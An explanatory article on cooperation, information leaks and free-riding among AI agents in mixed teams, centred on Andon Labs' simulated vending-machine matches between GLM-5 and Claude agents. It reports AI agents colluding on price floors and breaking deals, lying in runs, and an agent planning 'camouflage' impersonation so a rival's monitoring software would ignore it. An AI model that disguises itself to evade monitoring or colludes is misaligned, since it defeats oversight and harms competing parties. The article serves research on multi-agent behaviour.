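# Cooperation and competition in mixed teams of AI agents: leaks to rivals and teammates who free-ride

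## Why sharing with a teammate can help a rival

Mixed teams of AI agents are groups of AI systems where each agent has to help some of the others and beat the rest. For example, a company might run two purchasing agents that should share what they know, while its competitors run their own agents in the same market. Knowing a supplier's price is as useful to a rival as to a teammate, and agents that meet only by email or chat can find it hard to tell rivals from teammates. Researchers study this problem mostly in simulations, including a market of competing vending machines.

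### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, payments and orders, over many steps, towards a goal somebody gave it. The model itself only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that developers build around the model, known as scaffolding, which turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it as new input. Many agents run in a loop in which they plan, act, observe what happened and plan again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the tools can include memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents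 that divide up a task.

A goal in ordinary language, such as "Collaborate with your teammate and earn as much as you can", doesn't specify what an agent should tell its teammate, or what it should do when nobody has said who the teammate is. Reid and colleagues describe workplaces where this would come up, in which each department installs its own agents and agents start without fully knowing who else is on the network. They also warn that an agent typically accepts what another agent sends it without checking. In their invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. An agent that accepts a wrong number this easily may well accept another agent's false claim to be its teammate.

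### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

An agent's teammates are the agents it has been instructed to collaborate with. Its rivals are agents whose success counts against its own result or its team's. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, classifies these relationships by payoff. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) gives the usual three categories. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum setting, the rewards add up to zero, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, which covers everything in between, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

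Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are of this mixed kind. They add that this would remain true even if every agent were faithful to its own user, because agents whose users have conflicting interests will conflict too. Cooperation is still possible in mixed cases, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) rules it out only where interests conflict completely. In a market, though, cooperation can itself be a failure. Hammond and colleagues call it collusion when agents cooperate in a setting that depends on competition between them. A familiar example is a price floor, where sellers agree not to charge less than a stated price. Vending Times reported on AI models that made such deals and then broke them in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

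How far two agents' interests agree depends a great deal on how somebody keeps score. Joint scoring judges agents by their team's total. Individual scoring judges each agent by its own result. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the general case as a weighted sum:

*u* = *α* × (own payoff) + (1 − *α*) × (team payoff)

Here *u* is what the agent tries to maximise, and *α*, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on its own result. Joint scoring means *α* = 0, and individual scoring means *α* = 1.

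Suppose an agent has found a cheap supplier. If it shares the supplier's price, the recipient saves $1,200 a year, taken here as its whole gain, and the sharer loses $300 in sales because the recipient can now undercut it. These figures are invented for illustration. If the recipient is a true teammate and the scoring is joint, sharing earns the team $900. Under individual scoring, sharing costs the sharer $300 and earns it nothing unless the favour is returned. If the agent gives weight *α* to its own result and 1 − *α* to the team's, the value of sharing is −300*α* + 900(1 − *α*), which is positive when *α* is below 0.75. An agent can therefore care mostly about its own result and still have reason to share with a teammate.

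### The prisoner's dilemma

Individual scoring leads to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested it in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers two suspects in separate cells the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent.

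The encyclopedia entry has a second story which is closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. Supplier tips work much the same way, except that the sender still has the tip after sending it and pays in lost sales. Let two agents each hold a tip that the other lacks, with the same figures as before and individual scoring. The payoffs to one of them are:

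| | The other sends its tip | The other keeps its tip |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent sends its tip** | +$900 | −$300 |
| **This agent keeps its tip** | +$1,200 | $0 |

If the other agent sends its tip, an agent earns $1,200 by keeping its own and $900 by sending it. If the other agent keeps its tip, an agent earns nothing by keeping its own and loses $300 by sending it. Keeping the tip, which game theorists call defecting, is therefore the best reply whatever the other agent does. The same reasoning applies to the other agent, so both keep their tips and each forgoes the $900 it would have earned if both had sent them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because a player's payoff is highest when it defects alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only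 its own move.

Joint scoring removes the dilemma without changing the market. Each tip a teammate sends adds $900 to the team's total, whatever the other teammate does, so sending is always the best choice.

Repetition can help too. An agent that gives away $300 today in the hope of a $1,200 tip later comes out ahead on average if the chance of getting that tip is better than one in four. The tip has to depend on the gift, because if the partner would have sent it anyway, the agent gains nothing by giving. John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that cooperation can be stable when the game has no fixed end, for instance if each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. This fails when the players know which round is last. No favour can be returned after that round, so both defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they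 defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents running on Google's Gemini Pro in a game of this general type. The agents bid for shares of a resource, and each kept the value of its share minus its bid. The shares depend only on the ratio of the bids. Two equal agents earn 0.50 each if both bid 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, and 0.90 each if both bid 0.1. Agents told to consider only the current round ended up at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise earnings over all rounds, with no further hint, changed their bids slowly, and where they ended up depended on their random first bids. A third prompt explained that low bids would benefit everyone, and recommended matching a low bid and punishing a high one. Two agents with that prompt settled close to the best joint outcome.

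The prompt gave the agents both the idea of exchanging favours and the tactic, which weakens this as evidence of spontaneous cooperation. It does suggest that agents can keep an exchange going once they have the idea. The exchange was also fragile. In a model that Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' moves and written reasoning, agents put less weight on the others' earnings as the last round approaches, and almost none as soon as an opponent deviates.

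### Leaks, free-riding and withholding

A leak happens when useful private information, such as a supplier's price, reaches a rival. The sharer may have been mistaken about whom it was writing to, or a partner may have passed the information on. Leaks are hard to prevent because the agent is following its instructions to collaborate, but with the wrong agent. Hammond and colleagues call information a strategic asset, which any selfish actor has a natural incentive to protect, and an agent that wants to help its team has the same incentive towards outsiders. The recipient also has to decide whether to trust the information. Hammond and colleagues use the standard example of a used car, whose buyer cannot simply believe the seller about its condition. An agent that receives a price tip from a stranger is in the buyer's position, since a rival could send a false one.

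Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Here the tip reaches the intended teammate, who saves its $1,200 but never sends a tip in return, though it has one. Under joint scoring, the team is still $900 better off than if nobody had shared, but it misses the other $900 that a return tip would have brought. Economists study free-riding with public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports free-riding in such games by reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer.

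An agent withholds information when it has something a teammate needs and doesn't pass it on. When sharing costs $300 and agents are scored individually, self-interest would explain withholding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) rules out that explanation with a game in which sending information costs the sender nothing. Withholding leaves an agent's own payoff unchanged, whereas defecting in a prisoner's dilemma raises it, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap: the agent is told to help, but its own payoff gives it no reason either to help or to refuse.

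Fixing one of these failures can easily cause another. An agent that shares nothing will never leak, but it will always withhold information from its teammate. Whether an agent should stay silent towards a stranger depends on how likely the stranger is to be a teammate.

### How sure the sharer has to be

Return to the agent with the cheap supplier, and suppose that two teams compete and the larger total wins. What counts then is the team's lead. If the recipient is a teammate, sharing raises the lead by $900. If the recipient is a rival, the lead falls by $1,500, because the rival team gains $1,200 and the sharer's own team loses $300. Let *p* be the probability that the recipient is a teammate. Sharing breaks even when

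900*p* = 1,500(1 − *p*)

which gives 2,400*p* = 1,500, or *p* = 0.625. Sharing pays only when the sharer is more than 62.5% sure of the recipient. An even chance is not enough: half of $900 minus half of $1,500 is an expected loss of $300. In a market of four agents in two pairs, an agent that picks one of the three others at random finds its teammate one time in three, and loses $700 on average by sharing.

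If a tip has a benefit *b* to the recipient and a smaller cost *c* to the sharer, it is worth sending only when the probability that the recipient is a teammate exceeds (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). When *c* is zero, this threshold is one half, so the recipient must still be more likely to be a teammate than a rival. As *c* approaches *b*, the threshold approaches 1.

The threshold also depends on how the agents are scored. If only the team's own total counts, a tip to a rival costs just the $300 in lost sales. The equation becomes 900*p* = 300(1 − *p*), so sharing raises the expected score when *p*, the chance that the stranger is a teammate, is above 25%. Two agents with the same tip and the same doubts about a stranger can therefore be right to make different choices about sharing it if they are scored differently.

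These figures take *p* as given, but an agent has to estimate it. An agent that is 90% confident in its recipients expects to gain $660 per tip. If it is right about them only half the time, it loses an average of $300 per tip. At even odds, an agent that could verify for certain who was writing to it would share only with teammates and gain $450 on average, so it could pay up to that much for the check.

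The vending machine market combines several of these problems because agents there have to find their own teammates. Examining how they judge who is on their side isolates mistaken identity, and running the same market with every agent for itself isolates broken agreements. Free messages isolate withholding, a common pool isolates free-riding, and contests between groups isolate the effect of a rival team. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies temporary alliances in a conquest game with private negotiation. The last case, on how much to tell a partner, isolates oversharing.

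## The vending machine matches with hidden teammates

In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put four agents into a simulated market as two hidden teams. Two ran on GLM-5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude models from the American company Anthropic. Andon Labs told the agents to find their American or Chinese teammates, but didn't tell them which agent was which. In more than half the runs, agents teamed up with competitors, and they often gave supplier prices and strategy to the other team. GLM-5 won both rounds.

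Four agents that paired up at random would form the wrong teams two thirds of the time, so the results don't show that the agents were bad at telling teammates from rivals. They also don't show that the Claude agents lost because they leaked, since both sides can leak when the teams are wrong.

### How the Arena works

The matches took place in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' single-agent test *Vending-Bench 2*, with the same basic rules. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It pays a fee of $2 a day, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, its run ends early. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, and unsold stock doesn't count.

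The agent has to find its own suppliers by searching the internet for wholesalers. It emails them, bargains over prices and pays. The goods arrive at a storage space, and the agent moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal once the buyer is interested, and even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds.

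In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) lists tools for sending email, searching the internet, checking the bank balance, sending money, restocking the machine, setting prices, viewing the inventory and collecting cash. None is designed for leaking or keeping secrets, so an agent that gives away a supplier's price does it with the same email tool it uses to order drinks.

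In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Petersson and his co-founder described the set-up to Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, in June 2026. Four agents take part. They can write to each other, buy from the same suppliers and see each other's stock. They may also trade and work together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post about one of Anthropic's later models, describes a further tool that lets an agent report another for unfair behaviour.

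Agents in this market go by human names. The instructions for the single-agent test call the agent Charles Paxton, and in the messages that Andon Labs published from the Arena, agents refer to competitors as Jordan and George. These names don't identify the company that made each model, so an agent looking for a Chinese or an American teammate has to judge by what the others write and do.

A run of the single-agent test takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs puts the model's output at 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Four agents at that rate would produce 240 to 400 million tokens, which is consistent with the founders telling Latent Space that an Arena run contains hundreds of millions. Because runs are so long, an early mistake about who is a teammate can affect months of simulated trading.

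### What a supplier's price is worth in this market

Arena customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. Andon Labs observed this when Claude Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above the competition and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning". An agent that buys cheaply can undercut the others and still make a profit, so the price it pays its supplier matters more than almost anything else it knows. The other agents can see that it stocks Coke, but they can't tell from that alone what it paid.

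Agents also differ a lot in how well they buy. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". A good buyer could save a bad one a large part of its costs with one email.

In an invented example, a location sells 40 cans a day, every customer buys from the cheapest machine, and three of the four agents pay their supplier $1.00 a can. The fourth has found a supplier that charges $0.50. It sells at $0.99, a cent below what the others pay per can, and earns $0.49 on each sale, or $19.60 a day.

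Now suppose it tells one other agent about the supplier. If that agent is a rival and they compete on price, they undercut each other until the price is close to $0.50 and neither earns much, so the first agent loses nearly all of its $19.60. If the rival believes they are teammates and also keeps its price at $0.99, they split the customers, so the first agent loses $9.80 and the rival gains $9.80. In both cases, the first agent's team falls about $19.60 a day further behind the other team.

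If the recipient is a true teammate and keeps its price at $0.99, the two also split the customers, but their total is still $19.60. The tip only moves money from one teammate to the other, because the sharer was already serving every customer at the location. This is a worse result than in the earlier example of the $1,200 tip, where sharing with a teammate created value.

The real Arena is somewhere between these examples. A machine can run out of stock, and Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. When that happens, a teammate with the same cheap supplier can make sales that would otherwise go to a rival. Teammates can also stock different products. Some information, such as a warning that a wholesaler is a fraud, helps a teammate without making it much more of a competitor for the same customers. A team could share such warnings freely and still be careful about sharing the price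 of its best-selling drink.

### The matches between GLM-5 and Claude

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 on February 11, 2026. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), the model then led other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on several tests, including Vending-Bench 2. Petersson told Latent Space that the Arena's "US versus China" round dates from the time of GLM's release.

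The market had two GLM-5 agents and two Claude agents, so each agent had one teammate and two rivals. Each agent knew that it had a teammate and that the teams were divided by the country a model came from. An agent could write to the other three with questions and compare their answers before deciding whom to trust, or it could start working with whoever replied first.

The agents often settled on the wrong partner, partly because some models misidentified themselves. They passed on supplier prices and their own plans for competing, which are the most valuable kinds of information in this market. A rival can use a supplier's price immediately, because all four agents can buy from the same suppliers. Knowing a competitor's plans is useful for longer, and lets an agent set its own prices in advance instead of waiting to see what the competitor does.

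It isn't clear which versions of Claude took part, how many runs Andon Labs did, or what the final balances were, so the size of GLM-5's win is unknown. It also isn't clear what the recipients did with the information. A GLM-5 agent might have switched to a cheaper supplier after a tip from a Claude agent, or ignored the tip because it had already found a better supplier.

The scoring of the team matches is also uncertain. Andon Labs says of the Arena in general that "all scoring is individual". If that rule also applied to the team matches, the agents were told to cooperate but had no financial reason to help a teammate, except the hope of getting something back. "GLM-5 won" could then mean that a GLM-5 agent finished with the largest balance. If Andon Labs instead added up each team's money, it would mean that the GLM-5 pair earned more in total. The winner could depend on which method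 was used. If one team finished with balances of $9,000 and $2,000 and the other with $6,000 each, the first team would have the richest agent but the second would have the larger total.

### How often guessing gives the wrong teams

Call the GLM-5 agents G1 and G2 and the Claude agents C1 and C2. Four agents can form two pairs in three ways:

| First pair | Second pair | Are the teams right? |
|---|---|---|
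| G1 and G2 | C1 and C2 | Yes |
| G1 and C1 | G2 and C2 | No |
| G1 and C2 | G2 and C1 | No |

If the agents paired up at random, they would form the right teams one time in three. The first pair also determines the second, so one bad choice early in a run is enough to put all four agents in the wrong teams. For example, once G1 has paired with a Claude agent, G2 has only the other Claude agent left.

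Andon Labs found wrong teams in more than half of the runs. Random pairing would produce them about 67% of the time, so the agents may have been guessing who their teammates were. They may also have done somewhat better than guessing, since "more than half" could mean 55%.

The founders told Latent Space that they do about ten runs per model. They were describing their testing in general, but if the team matches also had ten runs, random pairing would have a 79% chance of producing wrong teams in six or more. Agents that formed the right teams half the time would have a 38% chance of the same result, so we couldn't use it to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that each model's average in the single-agent test comes from five runs. If the team matches had five, random pairing would again have a 79% chance of producing wrong teams in most of them.

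Ten runs could have detected only a large difference from random pairing. Random pairing gives three or fewer wrong runs out of ten about 2% of the time, so a result like that would have been good evidence that the agents could recognise each other. Ten wrong runs would also happen by chance about 2% of the time, and would have suggested that something was pushing the agents towards their rivals. A test at the usual 5% significance level needs about fifty runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing agents that are wrong half the time from agents that guess.

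The hosts of Latent Space raised a similar worry about the Arena, asking whether some of its findings were anecdotes from a tiny sample. Petersson replied that it depends on what one counts, since each run contains so many tokens. This is a fair answer for the behaviour they were discussing, such as lying, which an agent can do many times in one run. It works less well for pairing, because even a long run may provide only one observation of who teamed up with whom.

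All of this assumes that the agents form two pairs, but real agents might not. One agent could promise its help to two others, or send the same price list to everybody. Suppose each of the four agents independently picks one partner at random, and a run counts as wrong if any of them picks a rival. Then only one run in 81 would have no mistakes, and almost 99% would be wrong. By that standard, agents that went wrong in 60% of runs would be doing far better than chance. The meaning of "more than half the runs" therefore depends on what Andon Labs counted as teaming up with a competitor.

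The matches do show that agents readily leak valuable information to rivals. The agents were told to find a teammate but had no reliable way to do so. They could have kept their supplier prices to themselves when they couldn't tell who was on their team, but they often shared them anyway.

### Whether the leaks decided the result

When the teams are wrong, each pair contains one GLM-5 agent and one Claude agent, and either can leak to the other just as easily. If both give equally useful information, neither side gains a lead. Wrong teams can therefore explain GLM-5's win only if the Claude agents gave away more useful information than they received.

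As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, each tip to a rival shifted the gap between the two teams by $1,500 in the rival's favor. If the Claude agents sent three such tips over a year and received one, GLM-5's lead would grow by $3,000. That would be large compared with the average final balance of $8,018 that Andon Labs lists for Claude Opus 4.6 in the single-agent test. A few extra tips in one direction could decide a match, but only a count of the emails would show whether this happened.

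One side can lose more from an exchange without being more gullible. If the Claude agents were better at finding suppliers, they would have had more useful information to give away, so wrong teams would have hurt them more than the GLM-5 agents even if every agent shared everything it knew. Agents can also get different results from the same information. An agent that learns of a supplier at half the price gains little if it then overprices its drinks, as Opus 4.8 did.

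The single-agent scores don't support the other possible explanation, that GLM-5 was simply better at running a vending machine. GLM-5 led the open-weight models at its release but is not in the top ten on Andon Labs' current leaderboard. The tenth model averages $7,343, so GLM-5's average is presumably lower. In early 2026, Andon Labs was testing Claude models including Opus 4.6, which averages $8,018. If Opus 4.6 played in the team matches, at least one Claude agent had a better solo record than the GLM-5 agents.

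This is weak evidence, however. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.6's average over five runs with a margin of plus or minus $1,367, which is twice the distance to tenth place. The single-agent test also has no competitors, so an agent that charges high prices can do well there, then lose most of its customers in the Arena to one that charges ten cents less. If GLM-5 was quicker to undercut, it could have won the matches despite its lower single-agent score, whether or not there were any leaks.

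Luck could also explain a lot. If each round were a coin toss, GLM-5 would win both one time in four. Two wins are therefore not much evidence that it was better, let alone that leaks were the reason.

Someone with the records could sort the runs by who teamed up with whom. If GLM-5 won by similar amounts when the teams were right, the leaks probably didn't matter much. If it won mainly when the teams were wrong, the leaks become a better explanation. But random pairing would leave only about three correctly paired runs out of ten, and final balances in this simulation vary by thousands of dollars. Agents that find their teammates may also be doing better for other reasons, such as reading their email more carefully.

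A better experiment would use the same four models in three versions of the market. Each agent would know who its teammate was in the first version, have to find out in the second, as in the February matches, and have no teammate in the third. If GLM-5 won equally often in all three, neither the teams nor the mistakes about them would explain its success. If its advantage were larger in the second version than in the first, that would show that hiding the teammates had helped it.

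The wording of the instructions is also worth testing. The founders told Latent Space that in other versions of their market, agents behaved more or less aggressively depending on how strongly the prompt pushed them towards profit. "Find your teammates" also pushes agents, because it makes finding a partner a task, and an agent that finishes the year without one seems to have failed. Adding "share nothing until you are sure" might prevent many of the leaks, but it might also stop true teammates from exchanging information.

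### Whether the agents should have shared

The scoring rule for the team matches is uncertain, and it determines whether a tip is worth sending at odds of one in three. The table applies each possible rule to the same invented tip, which is worth $1,200 to the recipient and costs the sharer $300.

| What counts | Average result of telling a random agent | When telling pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own balance | −$300, plus anything it gets in return | The chance of a $1,200 tip in return is above 25% |
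| The team's total | +$100 | The chance that the recipient is a teammate is above 25% |
| The team's lead over the other team | −$700 | The chance that the recipient is a teammate is above 62.5% |

If the two teams were competing for the larger total, sharing with a random agent was a bad mistake. If each team only had to earn as much as it could, sharing was slightly better than staying silent, even though the recipient would be a rival two times out of three.

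Individual scoring changes the problem more than the other two do. The agent's real teammate then competes with it for customers like any other agent, and a partner is useful if it returns favours, whichever team it is on. A Claude agent that traded supplier prices with a reliable GLM-5 agent could end the year richer than one that found its real teammate and got nothing back. It would have disobeyed or misunderstood its instructions but still done well on the only number that Andon Labs normally scores. So if the usual rule applied, some of the cross-team partnerships in February may have benefited the agents that formed them.

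Suppose instead that the lead was what counted, so that an agent had to be 62.5% sure another agent was a teammate before sharing. It starts at one in three, so a single clue is enough only if a teammate is at least three and a third times as likely as a rival to produce it. Suppose a GLM-5 agent gets an email from another agent claiming to be a Chinese model. If a teammate would always write this, the email is enough only if at most 30% of rivals would write it too. A rival has a reason to lie, and a model that is wrong about its own origin could write it in good faith.

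If G1 establishes that C1 is a rival, the chance that each of the remaining two agents is its teammate rises to one half, still below the 62.5% needed. Ruling out a second agent identifies the teammate, so an agent with a reliable test would never need to use it more than twice. It would find its teammate after one test a third of the time and after two tests otherwise, an average of about 1.7. Since a tip to a teammate is worth $900 to the team, the agent could afford to pay up to $540 per test. An exchange of emails costs far less than that in the Arena, but it is only useful if the answers are reliable.

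It is also unclear whether any true teammate in these matches took help and gave none. Showing this would require a run with the right teams in which an agent received useful information but withheld useful information of its own from an agent it knew to be its teammate. That knowledge is hard to establish when the teammates are hidden. An agent that takes a tip and sends nothing back may be free-riding, or it may still suspect that the other agent is a rival. That suspicion would be reasonable at odds of one in three.

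## How agents judge who is on their side

To find its teammate in the February matches, an agent had to know which kind of model it was and work out what the other three were. Language models are unreliable at both, because they often get their own name wrong and tend to take other agents' labels at face value. Even if an agent correctly identifies a copy of itself, that copy may not be an ally.

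### Why a model can be wrong about its own name

A language model has no direct way to perceive which model it is. It can't inspect its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. When asked its name, it produces a likely answer based on its instructions and the text it learned from. Developers can put the right name in the instructions or train the model to give it. If they don't, the likeliest answer may be the name of a more famous assistant. Training text often contains other models' output, either because people posted it online or because a developer deliberately trained on it, which is called distillation.

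*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) sorted models' mistakes about their own identity into types. A model may give the wrong name, refer users to another model's documentation, or claim abilities that only another model has. The answers to indirect questions can therefore also mislead an agent that is trying to identify a stranger.

Many models misidentify themselves, but most do so only occasionally. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and four of those named Anthropic. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a test in which 102 models were each queried 56 times without instructions about identity. Either 36 or 38 of them (the post gives both figures) named another model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39%, but the fifth-worst model did so only 16% of the time. In the larger test behind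 ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, 48 models gave 50,700 answers in ten languages, naming the right company in 84.5% of them and a different one in 8.2%.

The language of a question can also affect how a model identifies itself. In the sweep of 102 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified itself only in Chinese, claiming to be ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. In a match between American and Chinese models, a GLM-5 agent might sensibly write to strangers in Chinese to find out which of them are Chinese models, but asking in Chinese could lead a Claude agent to give the wrong answer.

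GLM models make the same mistake. In ZenMux's test, Z.ai's models gave 246 more answers naming another company than other companies' models gave naming Z.ai. In 2026 a user reported that GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, insisted that it was Claude, although it was willing to check the configuration file of the software it was running in. But when the software company Opper asked GLM-5.2 whether it was a Claude model, it correctly answered that it was GLM. The question mentioned that models confuse themselves with Claude, which probably helped. Before GLM-5's release, a service called OpenRouter offered it anonymously as "Pony Alpha", and according to Hugging Face it correctly identified itself as GLM under certain prompts.

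Distillation is an obvious possible explanation when a model gives the wrong name, but the wrong name doesn't prove it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi's developer Moonshot, but not Z.ai, of training on Claude's output through about 24,000 accounts. A simpler possible explanation for Claude's own mistakes in Chinese is that the internet is full of text in which an AI assistant introduces itself as something else.

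### Lies and honest mistakes

Suppose a GLM-5 agent in the Arena tells a Claude agent that it is Claude too. It could be lying to get supplier prices, or it could be wrong about itself. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- **The same question with nothing at stake.** If GLM-5 claims to be Claude equally often outside the market, there is no need to explain the claim as a trick.
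- **What it tells other agents.** An agent that claims to be Claude to the Claude agents and GLM to the other GLM-5 agent is probably lying, unless it wrote to them in different languages.
- **Its written reasoning.** Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the sweep stated that it should explain that it was Claude, with no sign of a plan to deceive anyone.
- **What it does next.** A mistaken agent would look for American partners and send them its own supplier prices. A liar would collect their prices and help the other GLM-5 agent.

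Deliberate impersonation does happen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) quotes the reasoning of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent competing with other agents over a shared server. The agent planned to make its own program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone, and called this "camouflage". Similar reasoning in the Arena logs would be strong evidence that an agent was lying.

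If a Claude agent accepts a rival's claim to be a teammate without checking it, the agent shares its prices with that rival, whether the rival is lying or mistaken. A mistaken rival, though, may send honest tips in return.

How much should the claim count? If a real teammate always says it is Claude, and each of the two rivals says so with probability *r*, the chance that a stranger who makes the claim is a teammate is

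1 / (1 + 2*r*)

At ZenMux's average error rate of 8.2%, an agent that claims to be Claude has an 86% chance of being a teammate, so the claim is good evidence. If rivals wrongly claimed to be Claude 39% of the time, the chance would be 56%, below the 62.5% needed in the earlier example where the team's lead counts. If every rival falsely claimed to be Claude, the chance would stay at one in three.

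A single mistake can also make everyone else's honesty useless. Suppose one GLM-5 agent sincerely claims to be Claude and the other three agents identify themselves correctly. Three agents now claim to be Claude, and only one of the three possible pairs is made up of the real Claudes. If two of the three pair up at random, the teams are wrong two thirds of the time, as often as if nobody had said anything.

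In other settings, too, models accept claims they can't check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 measures how readily a model treats an unverifiable claim of authority or permission as verified. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this measure than the earlier Mythos Preview. An agent that accepts "I'm authorised to see this" has much the same weakness as one that accepts "I'm on your team", although the measure isn't about teammates.

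### How much agents rely on labels

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents see labels that may be false. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played games in which the whole group had to reach a common decision, such as electing a leader. Each agent voted, then messaged two others of its choice. All the agents succeeded or failed together, so an agent gained nothing by favouring its own family.

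In some runs the agents saw no model family names, in others they saw the true ones, and in others the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one. Without names, the groups of agents that tended to agree with each other were almost unrelated to model family. With names, agents split into factions by name, and when the names were false, the factions mostly followed the false names. Replacing the names with colours also produced factions. True labels also lowered the groups' average success rate at the task, from 96% without labels to 81%.

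Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether agents could have recognised their relatives by writing style. A model found messages from its own family slightly more predictable than messages from other families, even when the labels were false. Writing style therefore gave a faint clue to family, but the agents' votes followed the labels instead. Unlike in the Arena, the labels came from the instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

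Group labels also affect what agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had twelve models answer questions after seeing seven others give the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group. For groups based on model family, the rise was too inconsistent across models to be statistically significant, but the fall was clear.

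A rival that passes as a teammate might therefore find it somewhat easier both to plant a false price and to learn a true one. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of labels and halved the rate without labels, to 6.7%.

### The AI in the Mirror

If an agent favours its own kind, it should cooperate more with a copy of itself. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew and was then split equally, so each player did best by keeping its points, even though the group did best if everyone contributed.

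Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. This made nine combinations of instructions per pair, and they ran each combination for 100 games with each description of the opponent.

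In the first study, models contributed less when the opponent had their own name if both were told to be cooperative, and more if both were told to be selfish. The second study reworded the prompts and no longer reminded the models whom they were playing or asked for their reasoning. The table shows the average change in points per round when the opponent had the model's own name.

| Model | Both cooperative, first study | Both cooperative, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
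|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Long and Teplica conclude that the changes carried over to the second study in a weaker form. That seems generous, because the largest change in any combination fell from about 4.2 points to 1.3, and several changes reversed direction. When told to be selfish against a cooperative GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.85 points more in the first study if it saw its own name, but 0.32 less in the second. The reminders may explain part of the first result. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" about the rules and its opponent, and took the repetition as a sign that it should compete.

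A third study had four real copies of one model play together with the same instructions. The agents again either saw their own name or read only that the others were AI agents. Cooperative Sonnet 4 agents contributed up to 2.5 points more when they saw the name, the opposite of the first study's result. Selfish Qwen3 agents also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while selfish Llama 4 agents contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

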